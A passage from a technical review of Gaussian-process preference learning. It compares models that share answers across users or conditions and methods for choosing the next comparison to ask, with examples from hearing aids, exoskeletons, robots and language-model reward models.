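Houlsby and colleagues tested most of these assumptions side by side in 2012. They took 100 users from each of five datasets and split each user's comparisons at random into training and test sets. Each user had 30 training answers in the Synthetic data, 15 in Jura and 20 in the others. The table gives the percentage of test answers that each model got wrong, averaged over 25 repetitions:

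| Dataset | Shared functions, user features | Shared functions, no user features | Hierarchical prior | Product kernel | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16.2 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 22.6 |
| Sushi | 17.1 | 16.3 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 18.7 |
| MovieLens (films) | 18.2 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 30.2 | 21.7 |
| Election | 19.9 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 30.0 |
| Jura | 15.9 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 25.4 | 18.1 |

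Sharing usually helped. The hierarchical prior and both versions of the shared functions had lower error than separate models on every dataset. On the sushi and film data, the hierarchical prior cut the error by 2.7 and 4.9 percentage points.

Adding user features to the shared functions raised the error on all four real datasets, by between 0.6 and 7.6 points. The product kernel, which links users only through their features, did worse than no sharing on these datasets. It did best on the Synthetic data, which the researchers generated from their own model, so that users with similar features had similar preferences.

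Features may still be useful for new users, since they should help most before a user has answered anything, and every user in this test had at least 15 training answers. When Khan and colleagues ran the product kernel with its inventors' program and only three answers per user, it did slightly better than separate models. The number of answers could explain the different results, but so could the different programs and measures of success.

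The hierarchical prior, the older model, had a lower error than the shared functions without user features on three datasets, the same error on Jura, and an error only 0.2 points higher on MovieLens. Its biggest advantage was on Election. This may be because it learns what users have in common as a mean, while the weights on the shared functions have a prior mean of zero. If nearly everyone has the same ranking, the shared-function model has to learn that ranking separately from each user's answers.

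The hierarchical prior took longer to fit on every dataset, not only on the sushi data. These are the training times in seconds:

| Dataset | Shared functions, user features | Shared functions, no user features | Hierarchical prior | Product kernel | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 7.8 | 9.5 | 22.5 | 311.6 | 0.9 |
| Sushi | 5.7 | 4.3 | 20.0 | 215.1 | 0.8 |
| MovieLens | 5.3 | 4.0 | 19.4 | 69.0 | 0.6 |
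| Election | 13.1 | 12.4 | 20.9 | 120.0 | 0.9 |
| Jura | 3.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 88.5 | 0.6 |

The hierarchical prior took 1.7 to 6.3 times as long as the shared functions without features. The extra time matters for a website with a million users, but a clinic with 100 wearers can wait 20 seconds for a slightly more accurate model.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Houlsby and colleagues wrote their own versions of the two rival models and replaced the original fitting methods with expectation propagation. They expected this to improve the rivals, but the inventors of those models may have known how to set them up better. The Election data come from parties' vote counts in the 2010 UK general election, and the Jura data from concentrations of heavy metals in the Swiss Jura. Neither dataset contains individual people's answers, so although sharing helped most on Election, that result is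 weak evidence about personal taste.

The benefit of sharing also depends on how good the separate models are. In the crowdGPPL experiments, which used the same number of sushi users and answers, shared functions beat separate models by one percentage point, compared with 2.4 points here.

Finally, the comparison did not include a pooled model, which fits a single utility function to everyone's answers. Beating separate models shows that other people's answers are useful, but a pooled model might have performed just as well.

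### One person in several conditions

*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) modeled how much assistance people wanted in different conditions from exoskeletons, which are powered braces that assist a person's movements. It compared a linked model with both baselines, separate and pooled models. The study fitted every model to one person at a time, so the linked model shares answers between conditions and not between people. The mathematics is the same as for the product kernel, with a condition such as walking speed in place of the user's features.

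Six people tried 101 combinations of torque and timing for an ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds. Six people, three of whom had also done the ankle experiment, lifted weights with an elbow exoskeleton. They tried 26 settings in each of five conditions, which combined different weights with different amounts of exercise beforehand. After each setting, participants rated it as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable, and said whether it was better than, worse than or tied with the previous one.

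The researchers trained the models on short runs of consecutive settings and measured success in two ways. One was the correlation between the estimated utilities and reference utilities, which came from a separate model fitted to all of the person's answers in that condition. The other was the average of $-\ln p$ on comparisons outside the training run. With three possible replies, guessing scores 1.10. These are the results with five settings per condition:

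| | Separate | Pooled | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle: correlation with reference | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.720 |
| Elbow: correlation with reference | 0.476 | 0.392 | 0.526 |
| Ankle: average $-\ln p$ | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.810 |
| Elbow: average $-\ln p$ | 1.019 | 0.983 | 1.006 |

The linked model beat separate models on all four measures. To match the correlation that the linked model reached with five settings per condition, separate models needed about eight for the ankle and about six for the elbow. The pooled model predicted the elbow comparisons best, although its utilities were the furthest from the reference. None of the models predicted those comparisons much better than guessing.

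With 20 settings per condition, the linked model's advantage in correlation fell to 0.015 for the ankle and became a disadvantage of 0.016 for the elbow. The elbow figure is hard to interpret because the reference was itself a separate model, and 77% of its data came from those 20 settings. The linked model still did better than separate models on the held-out comparisons in both experiments.

Another test mimicked a new wearer arriving at an established clinic by giving the models five settings from one condition and all the data from the others. The linked model's correlation was higher than that of separate models by 0.135 for the ankle and 0.125 for the elbow. For the ankle, however, it was only 0.008 higher than the pooled model's, well within the margin of error.

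Baek and colleagues also used simulations to find out when sharing does harm. Linking conditions raised the average correlation with the true utilities by 0.122 over separate models when preferences changed smoothly between conditions, but lowered it by 0.123 when each condition's preferences were independent. They kept the length-scale for conditions fixed throughout. Tuning it might have avoided some of the harm, since a very short length-scale turns the linked model into separate models.

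A clinic cannot assume that sharing data across people will help as much as sharing it across conditions. Walking speeds have a natural order, and nearby speeds probably require similar assistance. People who are close in age or live in the same region may not have similar tastes to the same degree.

### Testing on new users

A clinic that already has answers from many wearers can test a model on its own data:

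1. Set aside a fifth of the wearers. Learn the kernels, the common mean and any shared functions from the others.
2. Divide the answers of each wearer set aside into a learning set and a test set.
3. Give the model 0, 5, 10, 20 and then 50 answers from the learning set, and predict the test set each time.
4. Do the same with a separate model for each wearer and with one pooled model.
5. Repeat the test with a different fifth of the wearers until everyone has had a turn.

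Holding out only pairs, as Houlsby and colleagues did, measures how well a model predicts the missing answers of users in its training data. *Density-based User Representation using Gaussian Process Regression for Multi-interest Personalized Retrieval* (2023) notes that most work on recommendation tests models this way, and instead divides the users into training, validation and test groups in a ratio of 8:1:1. Settings are chosen using the validation group, so the test users don't influence the choice. *PerSPL* (2026), which concerns reward models for language models, adapts the model to each new user with a small set of that user's answers and tests it on different ones.

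Fitting personal weights for new users does not always help. Eldagla and colleagues learned a common reward direction and a set of shared functions from 140 people, then estimated personal weights for 60 new people from 5 to 50 answers each. The personal weights never improved accuracy over the common direction alone, and with five answers they lowered it by 1.2 percentage points because they fitted noise. A model that averages over its uncertainty about the weights should overfit less.

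Plotting the error against the number of answers shows how long any benefit lasts. The horizontal distance between the curves for the separate and shared models is the number of questions that sharing saves, which a clinic may care about more than percentage points of error. At zero answers, a separate model can only guess, so the comparison there is mainly between the shared model and the pooled one.

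Either baseline can be surprisingly strong or weak, and a study that included only the weaker one would make almost any new method look good. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) used reward models to choose among a language model's candidate responses. On one task, a reward model trained on everyone's data did no better than choosing at random. On another, reward models trained on individual users' data did worse than the one trained on everyone's.

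Another check is to predict each wearer's answers with a model fitted to someone else. If that model predicts as well as the wearer's own, the personal part of the model has learned nothing about the person. When Eldagla and colleagues gave simulated users distinct tastes, a user's own reward direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On their two real datasets, the difference was about zero.

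Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two models takes a lot of test data. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of answers and the better one is right in 60% of those cases, a gain of two percentage points. With 1,000 independent test answers, the standard error of this gain is one point, so the gain is barely distinguishable from chance. Answers from one wearer are not independent, so it is safer to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole wearers rather than single answers.

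### Calibration and users whom sharing harms

The probabilities need checking separately for wearers who have given few answers and those who have given many, because the model relies most on other people's answers when a wearer has given few. A model can also be perfectly calibrated across the clinic but useless for any individual. If half of all wearers always pick $a$ and half always pick $b$, a pooled model gives each choice a probability of 50%, which is correct on average but doesn't help predict what any one wearer will pick. The average of $-\ln p$ shows the difference, because it is 0.69 for the pooled model and close to zero for a good personal model.

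An average score can also hide people for whom sharing makes predictions worse. In the earlier example with three users, the learned prior gave a new wearer a 78% chance of picking $a$ before they had answered any questions. If the wearer's true utility gap is 1 in favour of $a$, this prediction has an expected score of 0.45, which is better than the 0.69 for guessing. If the wearer prefers $b$ by the same amount, the expected score is 1.30. Sharing therefore harms the second wearer more than it helps the first. If nine wearers in ten resembled the first, the average would still be better than guessing, so the clinic would not notice the harm.

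*UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of personalised dialogue, found large differences of this kind. Expressive users preferred the personalised responses 62.8% of the time and critical users 61.3%. Users who gave little or no feedback preferred them less than 40% of the time. These users made up 65.6% of the population, which brought the overall figure down to 45.2%. Judged by that figure alone, personalisation would seem to have failed, although it worked for two of the groups.

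Some wearers will appear to do worse with sharing by chance, because each has only 25 test answers and one answer changes a wearer's accuracy by four percentage points. The clinic can split each wearer's test answers into two halves and check whether the same wearers do worse with sharing in both. If they do, the clinic can look for something they have in common, such as a type of hearing loss, and give that group its own prior or use separate models for its members.

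## Choosing which comparison to ask for next

Twenty hearing-aid settings make 190 pairs, and a wearer may have time to compare only a few dozen of them. The best pairs to ask about depend on what the answers are for. A clinic only needs to find one good setting to program, while a hearing researcher may want to predict the wearer's choice between any two settings, which means learning the whole utility function.

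These aims can call for different questions. Suppose the model treats the utilities of four settings as independent. D and E have estimated utilities of 1 and 0.8, each with variance 0.25. F and G both have estimates of −2, with variance 1. With $\sqrt2\,\sigma=1$, two possible questions compare as follows:

| Question | Information about the utility function | Expected rise in the highest estimated utility |
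|---|---|---|
| D or E? | 0.17 bits | 0.07 |
| F or G? | 0.41 bits | 0 |

One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The researcher should ask about F and G, because the model's predictions about them are less certain. That question wouldn't help the clinic, because D would still look better than whichever of the two won.

### Learning the whole utility function

Houlsby and colleagues developed a method for the first aim, called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It measures uncertainty by entropy, written $H$, and picks the question whose answer $y$ should reduce the uncertainty about $f$ the most. The expected reduction can be written in two ways:

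$$H[f]-\mathbb{E}_y\big[H[f\mid y]\big] \;=\; H[y]-\mathbb{E}_f\big[H[y\mid f]\big].$$

Both sides equal $H[f]+H[y]-H[f,y]$, where $H[f,y]$ is the joint entropy of the function and the answer. The left side is hard to use because it requires refitting the model for both possible answers to every candidate question, or 380 times for 190 pairs, and the entropy of a whole function may not be well defined. The right side needs only one fit and the entropies of a yes-or-no answer.

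On the right, $H[y]$ measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second term measures how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if we knew the utility function exactly, which is the noise. The difference is large when each plausible utility function gives one answer a high probability, but which answer that is varies from function to function.

Suppose the utility gap between two items has posterior mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and again let $\sqrt2\,\sigma=1$. If $h(p)$ is the entropy in bits of an event with probability $p$, the first term is $h\big(\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{v+1})\big)$. The second has no exact formula, but the curve $\exp(-g^2/(\pi\ln2))$ matches $h(\Phi(g))$ to within 0.003 for every gap $g$. Averaging this curve over the Gaussian for $g$ gives

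$$\text{information}\approx h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{v+1}}\right)\right)-\frac{C}{\sqrt{v+C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(v+C^2)}\right),\qquad C^2=\frac{\pi\ln2}{2}\approx1.09.$$

For a pair with mean 0 and variance 0.05, the two terms are 1 and 0.978, so the answer gives only 0.022 bits. For a pair with mean 0.5 and variance 2, they are 0.962 and 0.570, so the answer gives 0.392 bits. The second answer is easier to guess, with a 61% chance of going one way, but it is almost 18 times as informative. The first pair's mean and variance already show that the wearer is nearly indifferent, so the answer will mostly be noise.

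A simpler rule, plain entropy, uses only the first term and asks the question with the least predictable answer. The three settings that boost high frequencies by 10, 12 and 20 decibels show how this can go wrong. After the answer "A rather than C", fitted by expectation propagation, the possible next questions are:

| Question | Chance that the first wins | Entropy of the answer | Information about the function |
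|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 54% | 0.996 bits | 0.09 bits |
| B or C? | 71% | 0.87 bits | 0.26 bits |
| A or C again? | 73% | 0.84 bits | 0.25 bits |

Choosing by entropy alone leads to the question "A or B?", which is the least informative of the three because A and B are so alike that the wearer may hardly notice a difference.

BALD chooses each question without planning the ones that follow. Finding the best sequence of questions is generally intractable, but Houlsby and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that choosing one question at a time can perform nearly as well.

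### How well BALD works

The Laplace approximation is usually good enough for ranking items, but it can lead to poor choices of question. Houlsby and colleagues tested this on a cancer classification dataset, not on preferences, using extensive sampling to find the most informative question. BALD's questions gave about 8% less information than the best one with expectation propagation, and about 42% less with the Laplace approximation. Using an approximate curve for the entropy reduced the information by only about 0.2%.

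BALD also did better than random questions on comparisons made from three numerical datasets, although it occasionally did badly in the first few questions. The researchers suspected that their fixed hyperparameters were unsuitable when there was little data. They suggested asking the first few questions at random and then tuning the hyperparameters.

In their 2012 paper, Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD with up to 1,000 users per dataset. Each user started with three or five answers, and each method then chose ten more questions from a pool of that user's remaining comparisons. The table gives the percentage of test answers that each model got wrong afterwards, for shared preference functions without user features and for separate models:

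| Dataset | Shared: BALD | Shared: entropy | Shared: random | Separate: BALD | Separate: entropy | Separate: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 15.3 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 24.9 | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Sushi | 14.4 | 15.1 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 21.2 |
| MovieLens | 16.3 | 17.0 | 19.5 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 24.8 |
| Election | 9.7 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| Jura | 13.8 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 16.6 | 19.7 |

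BALD always did better than random questions. On the sushi data, choosing questions with BALD helped about as much as sharing answers between users. Separate models with BALD had an error of 17.9%, and shared functions with random questions had an error of 17.6%. Using both lowered the error to 14.4%.

BALD's advantage over plain entropy was smaller and less consistent. On Election, plain entropy did slightly better with the shared functions in the table and much better when the model also used user features (15.8% against 20.2%). It also did better with separate models on Jura. Since neither dataset comes from individual people, there may have been little noise for BALD's second term to remove, but this doesn't fully explain the large gap on Election. On Jura, the pool had only 15 questions per user, so any two methods shared at least five of their ten questions.

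### Finding the best item

To find the best item, a method has to favour items that might beat the current favourite. Expected improvement is a common measure of this. If the favourite's estimated utility is $f_{\text{best}}$, and another item's utility has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected improvement is the average amount by which the item exceeds $f_{\text{best}}$, counting zero when it falls short:

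$$\mathrm{EI}=s\,\big[z\,\Phi(z)+\phi(z)\big],\qquad z=\frac{\mu-f_{\text{best}}}{s}.$$

Suppose $f_{\text{best}}=1$. A setting with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1 has an expected improvement of only 0.0008. One with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1 has 0.12, because it has a reasonable chance of being much better.

This formula rates single items, but a question involves two. Bonilla and colleagues therefore calculated the expected value of information for each pair. Let $M$ be the largest expected improvement of any item now, and let $M_{i\succ j}$ be the largest after the answer "$i$ rather than $j$". Then

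$$\mathrm{EVOI}(i,j)=P(i\succ j)\,M_{i\succ j}+P(j\succ i)\,M_{j\succ i}-M.$$

The benchmark $f_{\text{best}}$ should stay the same in all three terms. If two settings have independent utilities with mean 0 and variance 1, comparing them has a value of 0.23 when $f_{\text{best}}$ is fixed at 0. If $f_{\text{best}}$ instead rises to the winner's new estimated utility after each imagined answer, the value falls to −0.04, because learning that a setting is good then leaves less room for improvement.

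The probability of each answer comes from the usual formula for predicting a comparison. With posterior means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, posterior covariance matrix $C$, and $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance of the whole gap, as in this paper, it is

$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{C_{ii}+C_{jj}-2C_{ij}+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

The printed formula lacks the square root and has minus signs before $C_{jj}$ and $\sigma^2$. For two unrelated items with equal variances, its denominator is $-\sigma^2$, so it would predict that the worse item wins.

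Bonilla and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi. They used ten-fold cross-validation, learning the hyperparameters each time from 50 earlier users. For each new user, the program repeatedly chose a question, updated the model and recommended a sushi. The researchers measured how far the recommended sushi's utility fell below the best sushi's, as a fraction of the best sushi's utility.

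Their method did clearly better than two others, even after only a few questions. One of these also used the value of information but treated the utilities of different items as unrelated. The other compared the current favourite with the most uncertain item, and did better than the first. Only the winning method used data from earlier users, so the experiment supports the combination of model and question rule but doesn't show how much the question rule contributed.

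The calculation is also slow, because the program has to update the model for both answers to every candidate question. Ten types of sushi make 45 pairs, so the program needs 90 updates before each question. With 100 settings, it would need 9,900.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Many hearing-aid parameters vary continuously, so there is no fixed list of pairs to score. Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches the whole range of settings for the one with the highest utility, choosing both items in each new comparison. It scores possible comparisons using a rule called an acquisition function.

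One such rule is the knowledge gradient, the expected rise in the highest estimated utility. It produced the last column of the first table. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, showed how to calculate it for comparisons without refitting the model. If the gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and $\sqrt2\,\sigma=1$, then the estimated utility of any item $x$ after the answer "$x_1$ rather than $x_2$" is

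$$\mu(x)+\frac{\phi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(f(x),\,f(x_1)-f(x_2)\big)}{\sqrt{v+1}},\qquad \tau=\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{v+1}}.$$

The formula is exact if the distribution before the question is Gaussian. In practice that distribution is an approximation, so only the step from one question to the next is exact.

For the comparison "D or E?", D wins with probability 0.565. If D wins, its estimate rises from 1 to 1.142. If E wins, E becomes the favourite, with an estimate of 0.985. The probability-weighted average of these two estimates is 1.074, which is 0.074 higher than D's current estimate.

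To find the best question when the items vary continuously, a program can search for four items at once: the two to compare and the predicted favourite after each possible answer. For a hearing aid with six parameters, that means optimising 24 numbers.

The usual alternative is the expected utility of the best option (EUBO), the expected utility of whichever item in the pair is really better. If the gap has mean $\delta=\mu_a-\mu_b$ and standard deviation $s$, this is

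$$\mathrm{EUBO}(a,b)=\mu_b+\delta\,\Phi(\delta/s)+s\,\phi(\delta/s).$$

Wu and Gardner explain that if the answers contain no noise, the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest knowledge gradient. In the first example, EUBO is 1.19 for D and E and −1.44 for F and G, so choosing by EUBO gives the right question for the clinic. *Adaptive KappaSharp* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints a version of the formula without $\mu_b$, which would give 0.39 for D and E and 0.56 for F and G, and so lead to the wrong question.

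Wu and Gardner compared the knowledge gradient with EUBO, random questions and a version of expected improvement designed for numerical data. They used six test functions with two to seven inputs and asked 100 questions after an initial random set. When they set the noise so that 10% of comparisons between very good items came out wrong, the knowledge gradient did best on all functions but one. It also did well at 30%. This version of expected improvement was also competitive, although it was not designed for comparisons.

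In a separate case study with noise-free answers, EUBO did slightly better than the knowledge gradient. After 50 questions on a function with two inputs, EUBO's best guess was 0.0182 below the true maximum, compared with 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient. EUBO was by then comparing items very close to the estimated maximum. The knowledge gradient kept its pairs further apart because it assumed noise that would have made close comparisons uninformative. Its performance therefore depends on assuming a realistic noise level.

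### Questions that leave items unconnected

When settings vary continuously, EUBO almost always picks two that the wearer has never heard. Suppose the wearer prefers A to B in one question and C to D in the next. The answers don't link the two pairs, so any estimate of whether A is better than C must come from the kernel. Shao and colleagues prove that comparisons leave the overall level of utility undetermined for each connected group of items. If every question introduces two new items, the answers eventually provide information about only half of the directions in which the utilities can vary.

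They correct the Laplace approximation by adding a penalty to the function $S$ that the fitting procedure minimises:

$$\tfrac12\sum_i r_i\,f(x_i)^2,\qquad r_i=\frac{\eta^2}{\eta+(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

This pulls the estimated utilities towards zero, most strongly for items that the prior links only weakly to the others. The setting $\eta$ controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty moves the peak but doesn't change the covariance, so the model doesn't become overconfident about items that nobody has connected. An adaptive version applies the penalty only once the model is confident about recent comparisons.

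Shao and colleagues tested this on 11 simulated problems with 5 to 20 inputs, asking 50 questions in each of 60 runs. The adaptive version significantly improved the result on five problems, by up to 24%, and made none significantly worse. Always applying the penalty improved the result on five problems but worsened it on two.

A more obvious remedy is to reuse an item from the previous question in each new one, so that all the comparisons form a chain. In the same tests, this was significantly worse than ordinary EUBO on seven problems and better on none. Fixing one of the two items in every question restricts the search, which evidently hurts more than the extra links help.

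Reusing items can still save money when new ones are expensive to make. For this reason, *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) compares each new candidate with the previous one. Fifty comparisons then need 51 candidates, instead of the 100 needed if each comparison used two new ones. The saving matters to someone cooking samples for a taste test, but not to an audiologist, who can change a hearing-aid setting for free.

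### Searching near a good item

With dozens of parameters, the possible settings are too numerous to explore everywhere. The methods in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* search near a promising item instead:

- **TuRPBO** restricts the search to a region around the best item so far. The region grows after several new items in a row have beaten the best one, and shrinks after several failures.
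- **GIPBO** asks the questions that should most reduce the uncertainty about the slope of the utility function at the current item, then takes a fixed-size step uphill.
- **PrefSQP** compares the current item with random ones nearby. It estimates both the slope and the curvature of the utility function, uses them to find the most promising direction, and then searches along that line.

In tests of these methods on functions with up to 96 inputs, local search did best when there were many inputs and the function changed sharply. Its main advantage was that it tried fewer bad items, which matters if a person has to experience each one. On smooth functions, methods that search everywhere were often as good or better, and the local methods could get stuck near a poor starting point. TuRPBO was the most robust because its search region is initially wide enough to escape a poor starting point.

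GIPBO was very slow because it refits the model for every imagined answer. On a problem with 32 inputs, it took more than four hours, while the other two each took about nine minutes.

All these tests used ten questions per input, so a problem with 32 inputs took 320 questions. A hearing-aid wearer would not answer that many. Reducing the number of parameters or starting from other people's preferences would probably help a real person more.

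### Letting earlier users choose the questions

Earlier users' answers affect the choice of questions whenever BALD or the value of information is applied to a model for many users. A simpler approach is to treat the earlier users as a committee and ask the new user about the pairs on which the committee disagrees. This adapts query by committee, an older method in which the committee is several plausible versions of one model.

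If earlier user $m$ would pick the first item with probability $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities, one measure of disagreement is

$$h(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}h(p_m).$$

This is the BALD formula with the $M$ earlier users in place of the posterior. Consider three questions for a new hearing-aid wearer:

| Earlier wearers' predicted answers | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
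| Half pick the first with probability 0.9, half with 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| All pick the first with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All pick the first with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Only the first question shows which kind of wearer the new person is. The second would score just as high on plain entropy, although nobody's answer to it is very informative.

The clinic can calculate these scores before the wearer arrives, which makes each choice fast. But the order of the questions would then be the same for everyone. To adapt the order to each new wearer, the clinic can subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the wearer's predicted answer moves away from the committee's average. A question then moves down the list if the wearer's earlier answers already make its answer clear, even if the committee disagrees about it.

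The committee is most useful at the start, when the model knows little about the new wearer. It works less well for someone with unusual tastes, because the questions that would reveal those tastes are the ones on which earlier wearers all agree, and the committee scores these zero. A few random questions would guard against this.

### Teaching robots and language models

In reward learning, the items are things a machine might do, such as a robot's movements or a language model's responses. The utility function is called the reward, and engineers use it to train the machine. For a robot, a Gaussian process can represent the reward as a function of features such as speed and distance from obstacles. BALD can then choose which two movements to ask a person to compare.

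Another option is to search directly for a good controller, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* did this for two simulated walking robots, whose controllers had 33 and 102 adjustable numbers. TuRPBO found the best controller for both robots, and the local methods tried fewer bad controllers than methods that searched the whole space. They started from the best of 165 random controllers for the smaller problem and 510 for the larger, and were less reliable without that head start. A simulated score decided the comparisons, and the larger search took 1,020 rounds after the random start, far more than a person could reasonably judge.

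Language models have too many possible responses, and usually too many recorded comparisons, for an ordinary Gaussian process. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation only to the last layer of a neural reward model. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into a list of features $\boldsymbol\psi$, about 512 numbers in the paper's model. The last layer gives the reward as a weighted sum of these features, $r=\mathbf w\cdot\boldsymbol\psi$.

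If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, then the rewards of any set of responses are jointly Gaussian, because each is a weighted sum of the same Gaussian variables. The covariance between two rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf w\cdot\boldsymbol\psi)(\mathbf w\cdot\boldsymbol\psi')\big]=s^2\,\boldsymbol\psi\cdot\boldsymbol\psi'.$$

So the last layer is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. With the features fixed, this is the model for one person from the start of the report, with a logistic likelihood instead of a probit one. Its matrices have about 512 rows no matter how many answers people give. But the model treats the features as certain, so if the network gives two very different responses the same features, the model will predict with certainty that they are equally good.

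To choose a comparison, the method draws one set of weights from the posterior and takes the response with the highest reward under those weights. A setting $\alpha$ controls whether the method pairs it with another strong response ($\alpha=1$) or with the response that makes the result of the comparison most uncertain ($\alpha=0$).

Cercola and colleagues tested this on a very small language model with 70 million parameters, against a baseline that compared two randomly sampled responses. With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of test comparisons correctly at the best setting, $\alpha=0.5$, and 56.1% with the baseline, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, it predicted 63.5% correctly at $\alpha=1$ and 54.9% with the baseline, in a single run.

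All the tested values of $\alpha$ beat the baseline, but the evidence is weak. The best $\alpha$ was chosen from the test results, and another reward model supplied the answers instead of people. The baseline also did worse with more data, which suggests a lot of random variation. At $\alpha=1$, the model's uncertainty affected only the choice of the first response, so the gain may have come mainly from comparing strong responses.

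The final aim is a language model that gives good responses after training, rather than an accurate reward model. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual practice of sampling both responses from the current model doesn't serve this aim well. In the theoretical version of their method, the two responses in some comparisons instead come from altered versions of the model, one that exaggerates what it has learned so far and one that partly reverses it. They prove that fitting the resulting comparisons moves the model in approximately the direction that increases the true reward fastest.

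In tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, a simplified version of the method reduced annotation and computation costs by over 40% in one of two training set-ups. The simplified version doesn't use a Gaussian process or measure uncertainty, and the preferences again came from a reward model instead of people.
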